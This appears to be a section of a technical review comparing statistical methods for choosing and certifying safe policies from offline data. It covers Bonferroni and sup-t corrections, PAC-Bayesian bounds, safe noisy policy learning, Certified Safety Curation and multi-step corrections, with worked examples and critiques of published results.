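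The algorithm's steps would work for trajectories if the user estimated each change from the difference between a trajectory's importance-weighted returns under the two policies. Given the earlier batches, this difference is unbiased when the behaviour policy covers both policies' actions. But small changes in a policy no longer guarantee small changes in the estimate. In the website example with 20 visits, raising the probability of advertisement A from 0.60 to 0.61 raises the largest possible weight from 38 to 53. The late changes, which Cram tests on the least data, could add most of the variance. The published theorems for a single treatment decision do not cover this case.

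### Estimating the best possible performance

Luedtke and van der Laan, in *Statistical inference for the mean outcome under a possibly non-unique optimal treatment strategy* (2016), also learn from earlier patients and score on later ones, but they estimate the average outcome under the best possible treatment rule among those that depend only on characteristics known before treatment.

Their main concern is that the best rule may not be unique. If a treatment has no effect in some group of patients, treating them and not treating them are equally good. A learning algorithm that follows the sign of the estimated effect will keep switching between the two as data arrive. This can invalidate the usual confidence intervals, and their estimator is designed to handle this problem.

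The same situation is a problem for Cram. If 30% of patients belong to such a group, the policy changes the treatment of all of them each time the group's estimate crosses zero, however late that happens. An estimate that fluctuates around zero keeps crossing it, so the stabilisation condition fails even though the changes do not affect performance. The user then needs the blended version of the algorithm.

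For a safety test, though, Luedtke and van der Laan's target, the performance of the best possible rule, is the wrong one. That rule performs at least as well as any learned rule, so a lower bound on its performance can be above the floor even when the deployed policy performs below the floor.

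## Learning and certifying on the same data without folds

Fold schemes and the Cram method test a policy on data that was not used to train it. Other methods choose and certify a policy on the same data. They make this safe by limiting either which policies the algorithm may return, which is fixed in advance, or how strongly the data can influence the choice.

### Bounds for every policy in a class

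Suppose the user writes down M policies before looking at the data and computes a lower bound for each of them from the whole dataset at level δ/M. This is the Bonferroni correction again, so the user may return any policy that passes, but here every test uses all n trajectories. For estimates between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's margin is

√(ln(M/δ) / (2n)).

The margin grows slowly with the size of the class. The next table uses 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05. The last column gives the number of safety trajectories that would produce the same margin in a single split that tests one policy.

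| Policies in the class | Margin with all 1,000 trajectories | Equivalent safety data for one policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.043 | 812 |
| 20 | 0.055 | 500 |
| 100 | 0.062 | 394 |
| 2,949 | 0.074 | 273 |
| 160,000 | 0.087 | 200 |

A user with 20 policies in mind can therefore compare all of them on the full dataset with the same margin as testing a single policy on half the data. With five rotated folds, each tested at level δ/5, the margin was 0.107, which is wider than the full-dataset margin for a class of 160,000 policies.

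However, the user has to choose the class without using these data. A neural network trained on the trajectories is not covered unless the class includes every network that training could have produced.

### Using the correlation between policies

The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case, in which the policies' errors never coincide. Policies in one class often take the same action for most people, so their estimates tend to be too high or too low together. A correction called the sup-t band takes this into account:

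1. Estimate the performance of all M policies on the same data, along with the covariances between the estimates.
2. Simulate many sets of M normally distributed errors with those covariances. In each set, divide every error by its standard error and record the largest result.
3. Find the value z* that these maxima exceed in only a fraction δ of the simulations.
4. For each policy, subtract z* standard errors from the estimate to get its lower bound.

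With 20 policies and δ = 0.05, the Bonferroni correction subtracts 2.81 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for a single test. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.9, z* is only about 2.18. The guarantee is approximate because the method assumes that the estimates are normally distributed and the estimated covariances are accurate.

### Several cutoffs in one safety test

*CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) applies this correction to threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score, such as predicted benefit or age, is at least some cutoff. Policies with neighbouring cutoffs differ only for people whose scores lie between the two cutoffs, so their estimates are highly correlated.

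The method still splits the data once, using 20% for tuning and 80% for testing. On the tuning data, it finds the cutoff most likely to pass the safety test. It then considers cutoffs with higher estimated performance, starting with those most correlated with the first. It adds a cutoff to the shortlist only if every predicted lower bound stays above zero after the correction for the longer list. The safety test applies the joint correction to the whole shortlist. If several cutoffs pass, the method uses the full dataset to choose the one with the highest estimated improvement. This choice is safe because the bounds hold jointly.

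Cho and colleagues also replace plain importance weighting with a doubly robust estimate. This estimate starts from a model's prediction of each person's outcome and uses importance weights only to correct the prediction errors. If the predictions are good, the corrections are smaller and the estimate varies less. The method uses folds to fit the outcome model, so that a person's own outcome does not influence the prediction for that person, but it does not use them to decide which policy passes.

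They compared the method with two versions of the single-split algorithm on two simulated datasets and on data from a French trial of job-search counselling with 33,797 participants. At δ = 0.05, their method passed a policy more than twice as often as the t-test version on the simulated data and 50% more often on the job-search data.

Most of this gain probably comes from the doubly robust estimate, because a version of the method that tests only one cutoff achieved similar increases. Testing several cutoffs helped most on the simulated dataset where large groups of people did not respond to treatment. The simulated data also favored the new method because its outcome model had the correct form.

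The other single-split version never passed a policy. Cho and colleagues used a Hoeffding bound for it, with a scale constant of 66 on the simulated data, instead of the clipped inequality that Thomas and colleagues designed for large importance weights. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how the exact version of the 2015 method would perform.

In a simulation where treating nobody was the best policy, choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain returned a worse policy more than 80% of the time. Every method with a safety test stayed within its permitted error rate.

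### Infinite classes

The union bound gives no finite margin for an infinite class, such as all neural networks of a given shape. PAC-Bayesian bounds can cover such a class because their margin for each policy grows with the policy's distance from a starting point, not with the number of policies in the class.

Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, treat a policy as a random draw from a distribution Q over decision rules. Before seeing the data, the user fixes a reference distribution P, usually the one that represents the behaviour policy. The penalty for choosing Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from P. If P gives equal probability to M policies and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln M, the same term that the Bonferroni correction adds inside Hoeffding's margin.

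One bound they restate from earlier work shows how the price enters. Let τ be a lower limit applied to the recorded action probabilities, Ĵ the clipped importance-sampling estimate, and C = KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). For rewards between 0 and 1, the following holds for every Q at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

J(π_Q) ≥ Ĵ − 2C/(τn) − √(2(1/τ − Ĵ)C/(τn)).

If τ = 0.5, Ĵ = 0.6, the divergence is 5 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.31 with 1,000 observations and 0.029 with 100,000. Sakhi and colleagues prove that their bounds are tighter than this one. Their algorithm uses all the data to find the policy with the best bound and deploys it if that bound is better than the current system's performance.

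The approach can work with flexible policies. In experiments in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022), an offline PAC-Bayesian algorithm learned randomised neural-network policies with competitive rewards and informative guarantees. Some bounds contain a parameter that the user has to set before seeing the data. *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (2025) addresses this limitation. All three papers deal with single decisions.

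### A shortlist protected by noise

*SNPL* (safe noisy policy learning) also starts from a finite class of policies but tries to avoid correcting for the size of the whole class. It uses all the data to find a short list of promising policies, then corrects only for the length of that list. It adds random noise to the selection to limit the overfitting from selecting policies on all the data.

The user chooses a goal outcome to improve and one or more guardrail outcomes that must not fall too far below the baseline policy's results. The algorithm then works as follows:

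1. For each policy in turn, compute a lower bound on each guardrail outcome relative to its limit, and take the lowest of these bounds.
2. Add random noise to this number. Put the policy on the shortlist if the result exceeds a threshold of zero, which also has noise added to it.
3. Stop once the shortlist reaches its maximum length.
4. Compute the bounds for the shortlisted policies again, without noise and at a stricter error level.
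5. Among the policies whose bounds are all above zero, return the one with the highest estimated goal outcome. If there are none, keep the baseline policy.

The noise makes the selection ε-stable, meaning that changing one observation can multiply the probability of any set of possible shortlists by at most e^ε. Differential privacy, a method for protecting individuals' data, uses the same condition. Bounds based on loss stability require the user to know how stable the learning procedure is, but here the algorithm creates the stability by adding noise, provided that outcomes are bounded and every recorded action had at least a known minimum probability of being chosen.

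The stricter error level pays for using the same data twice. In the notation of *SNPL*, α is the permitted error probability and δ is an auxiliary parameter between 0 and α. The adjusted level is

α′ = (α − δ) × exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/δ)/2)).

If the shortlist came from an independent dataset, the probability that at least one bound on it is too high would be at most α′. If the selection is ε-stable, using the same data multiplies this probability by at most exp(nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(2/δ)/2)) and adds at most δ. The total is therefore at most α.

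With ε = 0.1/√n, the number of observations cancels out. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the first term in the exponent is 0.005 and the second is 0.1 × √(5.30/2), or 0.163. The adjusted level is

α′ = 0.09 × exp(−0.168) = 0.076.

A better δ, about 0.001, raises the adjusted level to 0.081. The level falls quickly if the selection depends more on the data. With ε = 1/√n and δ = 0.01, it is 0.011.

### The text-message study

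The researchers tested the method on data from a randomised trial at a large technology company, which wanted to send text messages to users who would respond. Retention was both the goal and a guardrail, so it could not fall. Messaging costs could rise by at most 50%. The class contained 2,949 policies, and the researchers had about 13,000 observations for choosing and certifying one. They set the error level at 0.1 and repeated each comparison 300 times on samples drawn from these observations.

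The baselines for *SNPL* were a Bonferroni correction over the whole class and single splits that used 25%, 50% or 75% of the data for learning. None used K-fold cross-validation to choose or certify a policy. *SNPL* uses folds only in its approximate version, and only to fit outcome models.

With exact bounds and 8,000 observations, safe noisy policy learning found a policy to return about four times as often as the best baseline. With 12,000 observations, it succeeded in 99.3% of runs, compared with at most 34% for the baselines. With approximate bounds and 1,000 observations, it returned a policy about 50% more often than the best baseline. With 4,000 observations, the Bonferroni correction gave a larger average improvement in retention than safe noisy policy learning but returned a policy less often.

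None of the policies that safe noisy policy learning returned broke a guardrail. With approximate bounds and 500 observations or fewer, up to 44% of the policies returned by the split that used 75% of the data for learning broke one. That percentage is a share of returned policies rather than of all runs, so the overall error rate was not necessarily above 10%.

The study is weaker evidence for learning without a split than these results suggest. The full trial had about 1.2 million observations, and the researchers in effect split them, using about 99% to learn the 2,949 policies and the other 1% to choose among them.

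The published noise formula also raises doubts about how much the shortlist learns from the data. Each treatment had probability 0.5, and the formula treats one observation as able to shift a bound by at least 8/n. With ε = 0.1/√n and a maximum shortlist of ten, the average size of the noise on each policy's bound is at least

4 × 10 × (8/n) / (0.1/√n) = 3,200/√n.

The noise is about 29 with 12,000 observations, although outcomes lie between 0 and 1. When the algorithm reaches a policy, it is at most 0.2 percentage points more likely to shortlist it if its bound is 0.05 than if its bound is −0.05. Reducing the noise to 0.1 would require about a billion observations.

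If the study used noise of this size, the shortlist was close to a random draw. The method could still succeed because many policies in the class were already good and the correction covered ten policies instead of 2,949. But a user could draw ten policies at random without looking at the data and test them at the full level α, with no adjustment for stability. The study did not include this baseline.

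The researchers also simulated a problem with 1,000 observations and effects that were larger relative to the noise in the outcomes. The next table shows how often each method returned a new policy and the average gain.

| Method | Returned a policy, class of 2,500 | Average gain | Returned a policy, class of 500 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, learns on 25% | 51% | 0.051 | 47% | 0.046 |
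| Split, learns on 50% | 40% | 0.040 | 40% | 0.038 |
| Split, learns on 75% | 21% | 0.018 | 21% | 0.017 |
| Bonferroni on all data | 54% | 0.036 | 63% | 0.050 |
| Safe noisy policy learning | 20% | 0.024 | 19% | 0.021 |

Here the noisy shortlist did worse than the Bonferroni correction and the two splits with more test data. A nearly random shortlist would explain this, since it makes little use of the information in clear data.

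### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming's Certified Safety Curation selects safe trajectories from a dataset and trains a policy to imitate them. It is for users who cannot specify a cost for every step but can judge which of two short clips looks safer. A model trained on these comparisons gives every trajectory a safety score, and the method keeps the trajectories that score above a threshold.

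To set the threshold, the method draws 200 trajectories at random and records only whether each one's total cost exceeded the budget. It then tests whether the unsafe share of the selected trajectories is at most α, which is 0.25 in the main experiments. It starts with the top 15% of scores and moves to lower thresholds in a fixed order, testing each at level δ = 0.1 and stopping at the first failure.

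Suppose the dataset has 2,000 trajectories, so the top 15% contains 300, and 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories are among them. The selection breaks the limit if at least 76 of its trajectories are unsafe. If exactly 76 were unsafe, the hypergeometric distribution gives an 8.0% chance that a random 30, drawn without replacement, would include at most four of them, and a 17.7% chance of at most five. The threshold therefore passes with four unsafe labels but fails with five.

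This test is exact because the labelled trajectories are a random sample from a known, finite dataset. It remains exact even though the same trajectories helped to train the safety score, because the method fixes the selection at each threshold before drawing the sample. The labelled trajectories can also stay in the training data, since the method holds back only their labels.

Haroon and Fleming redrew the labels 2,000 times for each combination of task, random seed and sample size. The rate of false certificates never exceeded 7.8%. More labels mainly help the method certify selections that are clean enough. On one navigation task, Haroon and Fleming calculate that 200 labels give a 66% chance of a certificate and that 360 would raise it to 90%.

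### A safe selection and an unsafe policy

The certificate covers the selected trajectories, not the policy trained on them. Even a policy that imitated the data perfectly could exceed the budget in a quarter of episodes, and imitation is rarely perfect. In the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the resulting policy had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Policies trained to imitate only trajectories known to be safe also went over budget on three of twenty tasks.

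The result also depends on the learning method. Haroon and Fleming trained other algorithms on the certified selections from four tasks. Constrained Decision Transformer, which normally needs a cost for every step, stayed within budget in all 36 runs. Contrastive Preference Learning stayed within budget on three tasks but not on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, where the selection contained only about a fifth of the data.

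A policy can also be safe without a certificate. The method's policies met the budget on twelve of fifteen tasks, but the method issued certificates on only four. One reason is that the test counts a trajectory with a cost of 26 as unsafe when the budget is 25, even though the policy only has to meet the budget on average.

Haroon and Fleming compute separate bounds for the trained policies, using episodes in which they ran those policies. These bounds certified the expected cost on ten of the fifteen tasks for every random seed. They can't serve as a safety test before deployment, however, because they require running the policy. A user could instead set safety data aside first, run the whole curation method on the rest, and test the resulting policy with importance-weighted costs. That would certify the policy itself, but as with any single split, the data set aside could not be used for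 training.

### Longer episodes

Most of these methods cover single decisions because importance weights grow quickly over an episode. In the website example with 20 visits, the weights could reach about a million. The noise in safe noisy policy learning grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so applying the method unchanged to whole trajectories would add too much noise for it to be useful.

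Wei (2025), in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, gives a joint correction for a finite class of policies in multi-step problems. It weights each step by how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action, relative to how often the behaviour policy does, instead of multiplying the ratios along a trajectory. It then subtracts a critical value that accounts for the correlations between all the policies, much as the sup-t band does.

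Wei warns that correcting only for the policies that still look like possible winners needs its own proof, because the same data determine which policies those are. Correcting for the whole class is valid in large samples under the paper's other assumptions.

The assumptions are that the next state depends only on the current state and action, that the recorded episodes come from a stationary process, and that the user can accurately estimate either the weights or the long-term values, among others. In simulations with a single fixed policy, nominal 95% intervals worked well if either estimate was correct, but never contained the true value when both were wrong. A product of known action probabilities needs neither model, so a user who wants an exact guarantee may have to accept its larger variance.

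### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods by the policies they can consider, the data available for the test and the guarantee they give.

| Method | Possible policies | Data for the test | Guarantee | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single split, with or without inner folds | Any | Safety data | Exact or approximate | Any length, but weights grow |
| Bonferroni correction | Finite class fixed in advance | All | Exact or approximate | Any length, but weights grow |
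| Wei's joint correction | Finite class fixed in advance | All | Approximate | Many steps |
| CSPI-MT | Cutoffs for one score | 80% | Approximate | One decision |
| PAC-Bayesian bounds | Infinite class with a fixed reference | All | Exact | One decision |
| Safe noisy policy learning | Finite class fixed in advance | All | Exact or approximate | One decision |
| Certified Safety Curation | Any, but without a certificate for the policy | 200 labels | Exact, for the selected trajectories | Any length |

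If the user can list a few dozen plausible policies in advance, testing all of them on the full dataset is hard to improve on. No data has to be set aside to search for candidates, and correcting for multiple tests weakens each test only slightly. Folds have no obvious advantage here because no policy needs to be trained.

For a large class, the choice depends on how clearly the policies differ. When effects are weak, selecting on a small training set often yields the wrong candidate, so it helps to test several. The text-message study shows that a short list can work well in this case, but not that noisy selection is the reason. When effects were stronger, a single split with 25% of the data used for learning gave the largest average gain in the class of 2,500 policies.

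A single split is still better when the policy comes from an open-ended search, such as training a neural network on long episodes. Folds within the training data can guide the search, and the single safety test uses the full error level. This matters when importance weights are large, because stricter levels then depend on rare trajectories. In the text-message study, a Bonferroni correction for one outcome over the whole policy class would depend on the most extreme 0.003% of the distribution, where a normal approximation is least reliable.

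Inner folds can also be used to choose the candidates for a joint test. For example, a user could compare 540 learning procedures by cross-validation within the training data, retrain the best five on all of it, and test the five resulting policies together on the safety data. If the five policies behave similarly, the sup-t band widens the confidence intervals less than a Bonferroni correction for five tests would.
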